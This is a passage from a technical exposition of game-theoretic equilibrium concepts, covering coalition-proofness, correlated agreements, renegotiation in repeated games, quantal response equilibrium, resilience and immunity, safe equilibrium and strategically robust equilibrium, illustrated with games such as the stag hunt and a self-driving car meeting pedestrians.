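The pure equilibria are (U, L, A) and (D, R, B). From the first, players 1 and 2 can jointly move to D and R and get 3 each. From the second, they can jointly move to U and L and get 2 each. Neither player would then deviate alone from either joint move, so neither equilibrium is coalition-proof.

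Mixed strategies do not help. If player 3 chooses A with probability *a*, players 1 and 2 each get 2 from U and L and 1 + 2*a* from D and R. When *a* is above 1/2, they choose D and R, and player 3 should then choose B. When *a* is below 1/2, they choose U and L, and player 3 should then choose A. When *a* is exactly 1/2, they are willing to choose either pair, but player 3 strictly prefers A if they choose U and L and B if they choose D and R.

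Divisions of a fixed sum have the same problem. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) adapts an example from Bernheim and colleagues in which three players share five coins. Each player votes for a ranking of all three. If at least two vote for the same ranking, the player it puts first gets three coins, the second gets two and the third gets none. If all the votes differ, nobody gets anything.

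Since the payoffs add up to at most 5, the worst-off player expects less than 2 and the next-worst less than 3. These two can make a pact to vote for a ranking that gives them 2 and 3 coins, whatever the third player does, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium. Suppose the third player votes for a known ranking. The partner who gets 3 coins cannot do better. The partner who gets 2 could gain by breaking the pact only if the third player's vote put that partner first, but then that partner would already have joined this vote before making any pact. The pact is therefore self-enforcing, so no agreement on definite votes is coalition-proof.

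### Who can talk to whom

Under coalition-proofness, members of a deviating group can deviate further, alone or in smaller groups, but cannot recruit outsiders. In the coin game, the outsider, who is left with nothing, could offer the partner who gets 2 coins a ranking that gives that partner 3 and the outsider 2. Coalition-proofness rules out this offer, so the pact counts as secure. If members could recruit outsiders, every pact in this game would be open to a better offer, and it is unclear whether such a pact should count against the original agreement.

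The rule also ignores how outsiders might respond. Xue gives this game:

| | Player 3 chooses A | Player 3 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| U and L | 2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| U and R | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| D and L | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D and R | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 4, 1 |

The equilibrium (U, L, A) is not coalition-proof because players 1 and 2 can switch to D and R and get 3 each. Player 3 would then want to switch to B, which would leave player 1 with 1 instead of 2. If player 3 can learn of the deviation before choosing, player 1 should refuse to take part. If players 1 and 2 can agree in secret, player 3 cannot respond, and the coalition-proof reasoning holds. Coalition-proofness therefore fits private agreements better than open negotiation.

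For open negotiation, Xue proposes a concept that lets any group object to the current proposal and any other group object to the result, with every group foreseeing where the objections will end. In the last game, both (U, L, A) and (D, R, B) survive. In the matching game without a coalition-proof equilibrium, only (U, L, A) does, because players 1 and 2 foresee that moving to D and R would lead player 3 to choose B and leave them with 1 each. A weaker version always has a solution in finite games, though it may leave several equilibria.

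The assumption that players can talk is easier to defend than the assumption that they cannot make binding agreements. *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* argues that in real situations players almost always have some direct or indirect way to communicate, and that there is no way to stop groups from coordinating. The second assumption holds less generally, since people can often sign contracts. In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), the players in a prisoner's dilemma of any size sign contracts before the game, and these contracts make joint cooperation a strong Nash equilibrium.

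### Agreements that use a shared coin toss

Players who can talk can also agree to let a random event decide what they all do. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) allows such correlated agreements, both for the whole group and for deviating groups. In its model, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part, which they are free to ignore.

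Their main example is a version of matching pennies in which players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3 if all three coins match, and each lose a penny to player 3 otherwise. In one pure equilibrium, players 1 and 2 choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, but players 1 and 2 can win by switching to tails together. The other pure equilibrium fails for the same reason. In the mixed equilibrium, everyone chooses at random, so all three coins match a quarter of the time and players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. If both chose heads instead, they would break even on average. The game therefore has no coalition-proof equilibrium in the original sense. But if players 1 and 2 use a single coin toss to choose heads or tails together, and player 3 chooses at random, no group can gain by deviating.

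Letting players correlate their strategies can also rule out an equilibrium that was coalition-proof before. Two firms each decide whether to enter a market that has room for only one. If both enter, each gets −2. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither enters, both get 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each enters with probability 1/2 and gets −1/2 on average. Neither of the two pure equilibria is better for both firms, so the mixed equilibrium is coalition-proof under the original definition. But if the firms tossed a coin to decide which one enters, each would get 0 on average, and neither could gain by ignoring the result.

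Whether a plan survives also depends on when players can agree to deviate from it. In the game of chicken, each player can dare or hold back. Both get 6 if both hold back, and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose a mediator never tells both to dare and makes the other three outcomes equally likely, so that each player expects 5. Under a second plan, both hold back half the time and each player dares alone a quarter of the time, so each expects 5.25. Before the mediator speaks, both prefer the second plan. Afterwards, a player told to dare knows that the other will hold back, expects the maximum of 7, and refuses to switch. Moreno and Wooders reject the first plan because they let players plan deviations before the mediator speaks. Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg accept it because they allow this only afterwards.

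A coalition-proof correlated equilibrium always exists for two players but may not exist for three. Moreno and Wooders give a three-player game in which the player with the lowest payoff can always find a partner for a self-enforcing deviation that gives the pair payoffs of 2 and 3.

### Agreeing only on what to avoid

Players who can't agree on how to divide something may still agree to rule out some strategies. *Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) builds a concept on this idea without assuming equilibrium. A group will restrict itself to certain strategies if, for any given belief about the players outside the group, every member expects more when the group keeps to the restriction than in any situation where their best response would be a strategy outside it. Everyone then takes these restrictions as given and looks for further ones, until there are none left. The order in which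 restrictions are made does not affect the result, and some strategies always remain.

In the stag hunt, Hare is a best response only if the other player hunts stag with probability at most 2/3, and its payoff is then at most 8/3. Agreeing on Stag gives each player 4, so only Stag remains. In Game 1, both equilibria survive. Agreeing on (Down, Right) gives each player 2, but Row also gets 2 from Up if Column plays Right, so the agreement is not strictly better for Row.

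Ambrus also applies the concept to three players who divide a dollar by majority vote. Each gets an extra 100 dollars if everyone proposes at least a quarter for each player. The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium because the players can always disagree about how to divide the remaining quarter. But they can all see that they should propose at least a quarter for each player, and the strategies that do so are the ones that remain.

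Every strong Nash equilibrium survives Ambrus's procedure, but a coalition-proof equilibrium may not. In one of his games, all three players would prefer to leave the only coalition-proof equilibrium for another part of the game, whatever happened there. The equilibrium is coalition-proof only because that other part has no coalition-proof equilibrium of its own, so no move into it counts as self-enforcing. Ambrus reasonably concludes that coalition-proofness is reliable only if a solution also exists in every smaller version of the game.

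Pursuing group interests does not guarantee an efficient outcome. In another of Ambrus's examples, two players have a pair of strategies that is best for them whatever the third player does, but the third player's best response to those strategies leaves all three worse off than at a different, strict equilibrium. The two players would do better if they could commit to ignoring their joint advantage, much as both players in the prisoner's dilemma would gain if they could commit to cooperating.

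### Renegotiating a punishment

In games with several stages, players may be able to talk again before each one. Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, apply a perfect version of coalition-proofness to such games, including competition between oligopolists and cooperation over a limited number of rounds. The agreement about the rest of the game must be coalition-proof at every stage, whatever has happened before. This can destroy cooperation, as in a game that Xue takes from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston:

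| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| M | 6, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The pure equilibria are (M, C) and (D, R). If the players play the game twice, they can cooperate at (U, L) in the first round by agreeing to play (M, C) in the second round if nobody deviates and (D, R) if somebody does. Each then gets 5 + 4 = 9, while a player who deviates in the first round gets 6 + 2 = 8.

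But after a deviation, both players would prefer (M, C) to the punishment. If they can talk again, they will play (M, C), and the deviator will get 6 + 4 = 10. Both players can foresee this, so the agreement fails and they play (M, C) twice, for a total of 8 each. Being able to reach an efficient agreement in the second round lowers each player's total payoff by 1.

The same problem affects the threat to defect forever in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since both players would rather return to cooperation than carry it out. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed two conditions in 1989. A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the ways it can continue after different histories is better for both players than another. It is strongly renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is better for both players than any of these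 continuations.

Cooperation can meet the weak condition if the punishment benefits the injured player. Suppose a player who defects must cooperate in the next round while the other defects, after which both cooperate again. The injured player gets 10 in that round instead of 6, and so has no reason to forgive. The defector gains 4 now but loses 6 in the next round, so defecting is not worthwhile if players value a payoff in the next round at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff now. Players this patient also have reason to accept the punishment, because a player who resists it gains 2 now but delays the return to cooperation and so loses 6 in the next round.

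*Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* notes that repeating any equilibrium of the single game, however bad, is weakly renegotiation-proof because play always continues in the same way. Strong renegotiation-proofness can exclude such cases. The paper models renegotiation as a sequence of moves in which one player may get the chance to propose a new plan at the end of each round. A bad equilibrium can then survive if the players expect a continuation that punishes whoever proposes the change and rewards whoever refuses it. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of when payoffs satisfy the weak condition, and proved the result under slightly stricter conditions.

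### Minimizing the gain from deviating

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of nonexistence by looking for the agreement that gives groups the least reason to deviate. Their minimum average-strong equilibrium is a correlated plan π that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

*G*(π) = the maximum, over all groups *S* and joint actions *b* of *S*, of (1/|*S*|) Σ [*uᵢ*(*b*, π) − *uᵢ*(π)]

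The sum is over the members *i* of the group, and |*S*| is the number of members. *uᵢ*(π) is player *i*'s expected payoff if everyone follows the plan, and *uᵢ*(*b*, π) is the payoff if the group plays *b* and the others follow the plan. *G* is therefore the largest average gain per member that any group can get by deviating.

Such a plan always exists. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities in π, and there are only finitely many groups and joint actions, so *G* is continuous. The set of all plans is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set has a minimum. The minimum is 0 at (Stag, Stag) and at (Down, Right) in Game 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best plan is to toss a coin to decide who cooperates and who defects:

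| Plan | Largest gain for one player | Largest average gain for both | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both cooperate | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Coin toss decides who defects | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Under the coin toss, each player expects 5. A player who instead always defects gets 10 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 6. If both cooperate, each gets 6.

In the coin-sharing game, the players' best plan is to draw a ranking at random and all vote for it. Each then expects 5/3 coins. Two players who vote together for a ranking of their own can average 2.5, a gain of 5/6. No plan can make this gain smaller, because the two worst-off players never average more than 5/3. The concept gives an answer here, but the plan it selects is hardly stable, since two players can raise their expected payoff by half.

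The coin toss in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium in any usual sense, since each player gains 1 by ignoring it. The concept therefore seems more useful for a designer who can make small deviations unattractive than for predicting what players will do by themselves. Averaging the gains also assumes that members of a group can compensate each other. Rescaling one player's payoffs can change which plan the formula selects.

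**Welfare and exploitability.** Liu and colleagues also ask how high the players' total payoff can be if no single player may gain more than *ε* by deviating. They call the largest such gain the plan's exploitability. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total is 4 when *ε* = 0. It rises by 6 for each unit of *ε* until it reaches 10 at *ε* = 1, where the coin toss is the best plan. After that, the players can both cooperate more often, but the total rises by only 2/3 for each unit, reaching 12 at *ε* = 4. In every game, the curve of the highest total against *ε* consists of straight pieces and never becomes steeper, so an increase in *ε* raises the total at least as much when *ε* is small as when it is large. In the stag hunt the curve is flat because (Stag, Stag) already gives the highest total at *ε* = 0.

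Liu and colleagues review earlier results on how hard it is to decide whether a game has a strong Nash equilibrium. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2008 that the problem is NP-complete for symmetric two-player games, meaning it is NP-hard but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Mona Rahn and Guido Schäfer proved the same in 2015 for games in which players on a network want to coordinate with their neighbours, even if only groups of a fixed size can deviate. For general three-player games, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

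Minimizing the average gain is easier in one respect, because a linear program finds the best plan if the whole payoff table is available. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, and for large games that have a shorter description, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard, including when only single players can deviate. In many such games it is easy to find a correlated plan from which no single player gains by deviating, but not to find the one that minimizes the largest gain.

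The difficulty depends on how the players' payoffs are linked. Liu and colleagues draw a network that connects two players whenever both affect some player's payoff. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, but not with the number of players if few groups can deviate. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth. They also considered a version that uses the gain of the group member who gains least instead of the group's average gain, which is closer to Aumann's requirement that everyone in the group benefit. That version is NP-hard to approximate even when the payoff table is small.

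## Opponents whose mistakes do not vanish

Perfection tests an equilibrium against mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero. (Stag, Stag) passes this test, but if a hunter's partner goes after a hare two times in five, the hunter gets 2.4 on average from Stag and 2.6 from Hare.

Other concepts allow for opponents who keep departing from their best response. Only some Nash equilibria are resilient or immune, so these properties can help to choose among them. Quantal response equilibrium, safe equilibrium and strategically robust equilibrium replace the definition of Nash equilibrium, and their solutions are often not Nash equilibria.

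### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assume that players choose better actions more often but not always. In the most common version, the logit rule, a player chooses action *a* with probability

exp(*λu*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*λu*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* and the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. The number *λ* measures precision. At *λ* = 0 the player chooses every action equally often. If one of two actions is better by 1, the player chooses it 73 percent of the time at *λ* = 1 and 98 percent of the time at *λ* = 4. Costly errors are therefore rarer than cheap ones, as in Myerson's proper equilibrium, but their probabilities stay above zero.

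In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the probabilities with which the others actually choose, errors included. In the stag hunt, Stag is better than Hare by 3*p* − 2 if the other hunter chooses Stag with probability *p*. Both hunters must choose Stag with the same probability, which has to satisfy

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(3*p* − 2))).

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists. They also proved that, in almost every game, the logit version picks out a single Nash equilibrium as the errors disappear. To find it, one starts at *λ* = 0 and follows the solutions as *λ* rises. The software package Gambit does this by alternating between a prediction and a correction, which work as follows in the stag hunt:

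1. At *λ* = 0, *p* is 1/2. Stag is then worth 2 and Hare 2.5, so *p* falls as *λ* rises, at first by 1/8 per unit of *λ*.
2. Extending this straight line to *λ* = 0.5 gives a predicted *p* of 0.4375.
3. Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeated linear approximation, corrects this to 0.402.
4. The next prediction starts from the corrected point.

The curve must lead to (Hare, Hare), because Hare is the better action whenever *p* is below 2/3, so the hunters keep choosing it more than half the time. The same argument applies whenever players choose better actions more often, not only under the logit formula.

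| Precision *λ* | Stag hunt: probability of Stag | Game 1: probability of Up and of Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.0003, 0.77 or 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the precision *λ* exceeds about 3.1, the stag hunt gains two more solutions, one near (Stag, Stag) and one that approaches the mixed equilibrium as *λ* grows. At that precision, a hunter who is certain that the other will hunt stag still chooses Hare about 4 percent of the time. These errors compound, because each hunter's errors make Stag less attractive to the other, who then chooses Hare more often. If the probability of Stag starts below the middle solution, it falls steadily. That threshold is 0.77 at *λ* = 4, compared with 2/3 without noise.

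Because Down is weakly dominated in Game 1, Row always plays Up more than half the time, and the only solution leads to (Up, Left). Errors help both players. Each player's average payoff is 1 + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of Up and of Left, so it falls from 1.25 to 1 as their play becomes more precise.

**Does the curve always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium?** Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, concluded that it does in two-by-two games. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that it need not. A small example confirms this:

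| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

(B, B) is risk-dominant, because the product of the deviation losses is 6 there and 5 at (A, A). But when both players choose at random, Row prefers A by 1 and Column prefers B by 1/2, so Row's choices respond more strongly as precision rises. At *λ* ≈ 0.69, Row plays A with probability 2/3, which makes Column indifferent. From then on both players favour A, and the curve ends at (A, A).

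If we divide Row's payoffs by three, the curve ends at (B, B), although Row's preferences and the risk-dominant equilibrium do not change. This happens because, under the logit rule, players choose more carefully when their payoffs are larger. That makes sense when both players receive money and care about it equally, but not when the payoffs only represent each player's own preferences.

Selection is more reliable when both players lose more by deviating from one equilibrium than from the other, as in the stag hunt. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) identifies conditions on a two-by-two game's payoffs under which a large family of error models all lead to the same Nash equilibrium.

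One can derive quantal responses by adding a random error to each action's payoff and letting the player choose the action with the highest total. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that, without further restrictions on the errors, quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in any game given as a payoff table. For example, suppose one action is worth 1 and another 2, and only the first has an error, which is +2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise. The error averages zero, yet the player chooses the worse action 90 percent of the time.

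Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that this requires different errors for different actions. If all errors are independent and have the same distribution, a player with two actions chooses the better one more than half the time. Two hunters could then never each choose Stag with probability 0.6, for example, because Hare would be the better action. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, impose such restrictions directly on the players' responses, requiring that an action become more likely when its payoff rises and that better actions be more likely than worse ones. The reply succeeds, although in many games these conditions still allow a wide range of behaviour.

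Persistent errors can reverse a Nash prediction. Suppose everyone in a group benefits if at least one member volunteers, and volunteering costs a quarter of the benefit. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers is 1/16 with two players and 1/8 with three, and it approaches 1/4 as the group grows. In a logit equilibrium, each member's probability of volunteering stays above a fixed minimum, because volunteering can never reduce a member's payoff by more than its cost. The chance that nobody volunteers therefore approaches zero as the group grows.

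### Resilience and immunity

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, make no assumption about the probability of errors. They were designing protocols for computer networks, where some users may collude and others may behave in ways the designer did not foresee. They define two properties:

- An equilibrium is ***k*-resilient** if no member of any group of up to *k* players can gain when the group changes its strategies together.
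- An equilibrium is ***t*-immune** if no change of strategy by up to *t* players, however strange, lowers the payoff of anyone else.

An equilibrium is resilient if players pursuing their own interests cannot gain by deviating from it, and immune if other players' deviations do not harm those who stick to it. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient.

In one game, each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In all other cases everyone gets 0. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not 2-resilient, because two players who switch to 1 together each get 2 instead of 1.

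The 2006 definition counts a group's deviation even if only one member gains. In the battle of the sexes, moving both players from the opera to the football helps player 2 and hurts player 1, so the opera equilibrium is not 2-resilient. Abraham and colleagues chose this strict version because one player may control the others, for example by hijacking several computers, or pay them to take part. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) calls the strict version "strong" resilience and uses plain "resilience" for the weaker version, in which every member must gain. If the group can be of any size, the weaker version is Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium.

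Resilience can make cooperation possible among people who don't trust each other. Suppose someone splits a secret into shares that are all needed to reconstruct it. Each player wants to learn the secret, preferably alone, so would like to see the other shares without revealing their own. In the solution by Abraham and colleagues, a mediator deals new shares in each round. The shares encode the secret with probability *α* and a worthless value otherwise, and nobody can tell which. All players then reveal their shares at once, and the process stops for good if anyone withholds a share.

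Suppose the secret is worth 1 to a player if everyone learns it, 3 if only that player does, and 0 if nobody does. Holding back is worth 3*α* on average and revealing is worth 1, so revealing is at least as good if *α* is at most 1/3. The same is true for any group that doesn't include all the players, because it still lacks somebody's share. The players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic calculation.

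#### Staying to bargain

Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in a review also titled *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, use a bargaining game to show that resilience does not imply immunity. Each of *n* players stays or goes home. If all stay, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays gets 0 if anyone else goes home.

When everyone stays, all players get the highest payoff in the game, so no group of any size can gain by deviating from this equilibrium. But if one player goes home, even by mistake, everyone else's payoff drops from 2 to 0.

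The game has another equilibrium, in which everyone goes home. This equilibrium is immune to any number of erratic players, because someone who goes home gets 1 whatever the others do. The only coalition that can gain by deviating is the whole group, since those who stay get nothing unless all stay.

Immunity is a demanding test, because it ignores how likely the erratic behaviour is. If each of the others independently goes home with probability *e*, staying is worth 2(1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻¹ and leaving is worth 1. Staying is therefore better as long as *e* is below about 7 percent with ten players, or about 0.7 percent with a hundred. Everyone staying is a strict equilibrium, and therefore perfect, for any number of players, but in a large group it is reasonable to go home.

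In the stag hunt, (Hare, Hare) is immune to one deviator, because Row's payoff rises from 2 to 3 if Column switches to Stag. (Stag, Stag) is not immune, because Row's payoff falls from 4 to 0 if Column switches to Hare. But (Stag, Stag) ranks higher by resilience, as it did by strong Nash equilibrium. Game 1 has the same conflict, since (Up, Left) is immune but not 2-resilient, and (Down, Right) is 2-resilient but not immune.

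#### Combining the two

An equilibrium is (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is *t*-immune and the strategies of any group of up to *k* players remain their best choice whatever up to *t* others do. This condition is stronger than being both *k*-resilient and *t*-immune. (Hare, Hare) is 1-resilient and 1-immune, but it is not (1, 1)-robust, because Row would do better with Stag if Column deviated to Stag. (Up, Left) is (1, 1)-robust, because Up is never worse than Down.

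Few games have such an equilibrium. Suppose computers in a network must exchange messages to achieve a useful goal, and sending a message slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern show that no (1, 1)-robust equilibrium achieves the goal, however many computers there are. Some computer must send the first message, and if the recipient is faulty and never communicates with anyone, the sender would have done better not to send it.

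A trusted mediator can help in some games that have no robust equilibrium. Halpern reports in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that the players can replace the mediator by talking among themselves if there are more than 3*k* + 3*t* of them, where *k* is the number of possible defectors and *t* the number of possible faulty players. With one of each, that takes at least seven players.

Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern also describe less strict alternatives. Players could assign probabilities to who will misbehave and how, or choose the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. Safe equilibrium combines the two by assuming a fixed probability of the worst behaviour.

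### Safe equilibrium

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) models opponents who are rational most of the time and arbitrary otherwise. Players prepare for the worst arbitrary behaviour. In a two-player game, each player plays a best response to the opponent's whole strategy with probability 1 − *ε* and whatever is worst for the opponent with probability *ε*. The two players can have different values of *ε*.

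In the stag hunt, Hare is always the worst thing a partner can do. It gives a stag hunter 0 instead of 4 and a hare hunter 2 instead of 3. If rational hunters choose Stag, a hunter therefore meets Stag with probability 1 − *ε* and expects

- 4(1 − *ε*) from Stag,
- 3(1 − *ε*) + 2*ε* = 3 − *ε* from Hare.

Stag is at least as good as Hare if 4 − 4*ε* ≥ 3 − *ε*, so (Stag, Stag) remains an equilibrium only for *ε* ≤ 1/3. The limit is 1/3 because a stag hunter must be at least 2/3 confident that the partner will choose Stag, the same threshold that makes (Hare, Hare) risk-dominant. If rational hunters choose Hare, everyone does, so (Hare, Hare) remains an equilibrium for every *ε*. If the partner's errors were random instead of hostile, half of them would be harmless and (Stag, Stag) would remain an equilibrium up to *ε* = 2/3.

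In Game 1, Column hurts Row most by playing Left, so any positive *ε* makes Up better than Down, and only (Up, Left) survives.

Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists by treating the game as one with four players. Each original player becomes a rational player and a hostile one, whose choices have weights 1 − *ε* and *ε* respectively. The new game has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's theorem, which gives a safe equilibrium of the original.

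Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. To prove this, Ganzfried adds an extra action to any game. The action is worse for the player who uses it than any other action, and it gives the opponent less than any original outcome. Rational players never use it, and hostile players always do. Against a hostile player, all the original actions give the same payoff, so hostility does not affect which of them is best. The strategies that rational players use in a safe equilibrium therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The proof works for any fixed *ε* below 1.

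As *ε* grows, safe strategies move from Nash equilibrium towards maximin strategies, which maximize the payoff that a player can guarantee. Ganzfried's example is a version of chicken in which two drivers head for a narrow bridge:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten. This remains a safe strategy if the other driver is hostile with a probability of up to 1/10, because the rational part of the other driver can go straight less often and keep the overall rate at 1/10. Above that probability, the overall rate is higher than 1/10 even if the rational part always swerves, so the only safe strategy is to swerve.

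In other games, some safe strategies lie between the Nash and maximin strategies. One example is a game in which a defender chooses which of three targets to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack. Ganzfried finds that if the attacker is hostile with a probability between 0.314 and 0.569, the defender should use a strategy that is neither the Nash nor the maximin one.

The definition is less natural with more than two players. It has to single out one player and assume that the others, when irrational, all try to harm that player. An equilibrium that is safe for one player may not be safe for another.

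### Strategically robust equilibrium

In a safe equilibrium, the hostile behaviour does happen. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025), each player instead guards against behaviour that may never occur. Each player knows the opponents' equilibrium strategies but also considers every other strategy within a distance *ε* of them, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the worst of these.

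The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one strategy into another. In the simplest version, all actions are equally far apart, so an opponent who is supposed to play Stag for certain may play it with any probability from 1 − *ε* to 1. An analyst can also treat some actions as closer together, so that playing 11 instead of 10 counts as a smaller error than playing 100. With several opponents, the set includes strategies in which they coordinate their deviations.

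At *ε* = 0 the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium, and when *ε* is large enough to allow every opponent strategy, it gives maximin strategies. A strategically robust equilibrium exists whenever the usual conditions for a Nash equilibrium hold. Computing an approximate one is in PPAD, so it is no harder than computing an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt and Game 1, the results are the same as for safe equilibrium. (Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium up to *ε* = 1/3, (Down, Right) is not an equilibrium for any positive *ε*, and (Hare, Hare) and (Up, Left) are equilibria for every *ε*.

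#### The car and the family

In Lanzetti and colleagues' main example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross.

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain | The car's best outcome | Crash at full speed: −50 for the car, −100 for the family |
| Decelerate | Slightly worse for the car | Crash at low speed |
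| Stop | Nobody moves, and the car gets 0 | The family crosses safely, and the car gets 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, (Maintain, Wait) and (Stop, Cross), and a mixed one. (Decelerate, Wait) is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family is certain to wait, the car does better by maintaining its speed. It is also not the maximin pair, which is (Stop, Wait) and leaves both the car and the family stationary.

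Now let each side allow for deviations of up to *ε*:

| *ε* | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | (Maintain, Wait), (Stop, Cross) and a mixed one |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | (Decelerate, Wait), (Stop, Cross) and a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | (Decelerate, Wait) |
| 0.66 and above | (Stop, Wait) |

1. At (Maintain, Wait), the car allows for a probability *ε* that the family will cross. Slowing down has a small cost if the family waits and prevents a much larger loss if it crosses. The switch at 0.03 implies that the loss prevented is roughly 30 times the cost.
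2. At (Stop, Cross), the family allows for a probability *ε* that the car will keep going. At 0.11 this risk outweighs the benefit of crossing.
3. At (Decelerate, Wait), the family has no reason to cross, because it would be hit. The car would stop only if the chance of a low-speed crash were so high that moving at all was not worthwhile. That happens at about 0.65, which implies that such a crash costs the car about half as much as it gains by passing slowly.

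(Decelerate, Wait) is therefore the only solution over a wide range of *ε*, and it matches what careful drivers do. But the concept does not determine a single solution when *ε* is small, or which *ε* is right.

#### When caution raises everyone's payoff

Lanzetti and colleagues found several games in which robustness gave all players a higher payoff. One is an inspection game between a worker and an employer:

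| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The worker gets 5 on average and the employer −2.5.

With a robustness level of *ε*, the worker acts as if the inspection rate were *ε* higher than it is, and so is willing to mix only if the true rate is 1/2 − *ε*. The employer similarly overestimates the shirking rate by *ε*, so the true shirking rate is also 1/2 − *ε*. At *ε* = 0.2, both rates fall to 0.3, and the payoffs rise to 5.6 for the worker and −0.1 for the employer. Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium for every *ε* between 0 and 1/2.

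The second game is a public good game. Each of two players gets 1 if at least one contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each contributes with probability 0.6 and gets 0.6 on average. Players who fear that the other will contribute less often than planned contribute with probability 0.6 + *ε*. Their average payoff peaks at 0.64 when *ε* = 0.2 and falls back to 0.6 when *ε* = 0.4, where both always contribute. The gain is small and is only over the mixed equilibrium. The game also has Nash equilibria in which only one player contributes, and these give that player 0.6 and the other 1.

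The third is a two-driver routing game in which adding a road makes the worst Nash equilibrium slower for both drivers. Robustness shortened both travel times.

The stag hunt shows that robustness can also lower everyone's payoff. Once *ε* exceeds 1/3, the hunters can reach only (Hare, Hare) and get 2 each instead of 4. Caution helps in the inspection game because it makes each player act in a way that benefits the other, but in the stag hunt it makes both hunters stop cooperating.

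### Who errs, how far and in what way

| Concept | Who errs | How far | In what way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | Every player | Depends on precision; costly errors are rarer | At random |
| *t*-immunity | Up to *t* players, and nobody knows which | No limit | In any way, including with hostility |
| Safe equilibrium | Each opponent, with probability *ε* | Any action | With hostility |
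| Strategically robust equilibrium | Possibly nobody, but every player guards against errors | Within a distance *ε* of the equilibrium | In the worst way for the player guarding against them |

(Hare, Hare) and (Up, Left) fare better under all four concepts, though for different reasons. The concepts differ most in how much error (Stag, Stag) can withstand. It fails immunity if even one erratic partner is possible. It remains both a safe equilibrium and a strategically robust equilibrium up to an error probability of one third. In quantal response equilibrium, a tendency to err 4 percent of the time is enough to undermine it, because both hunters make errors and each adjusts to the other's.

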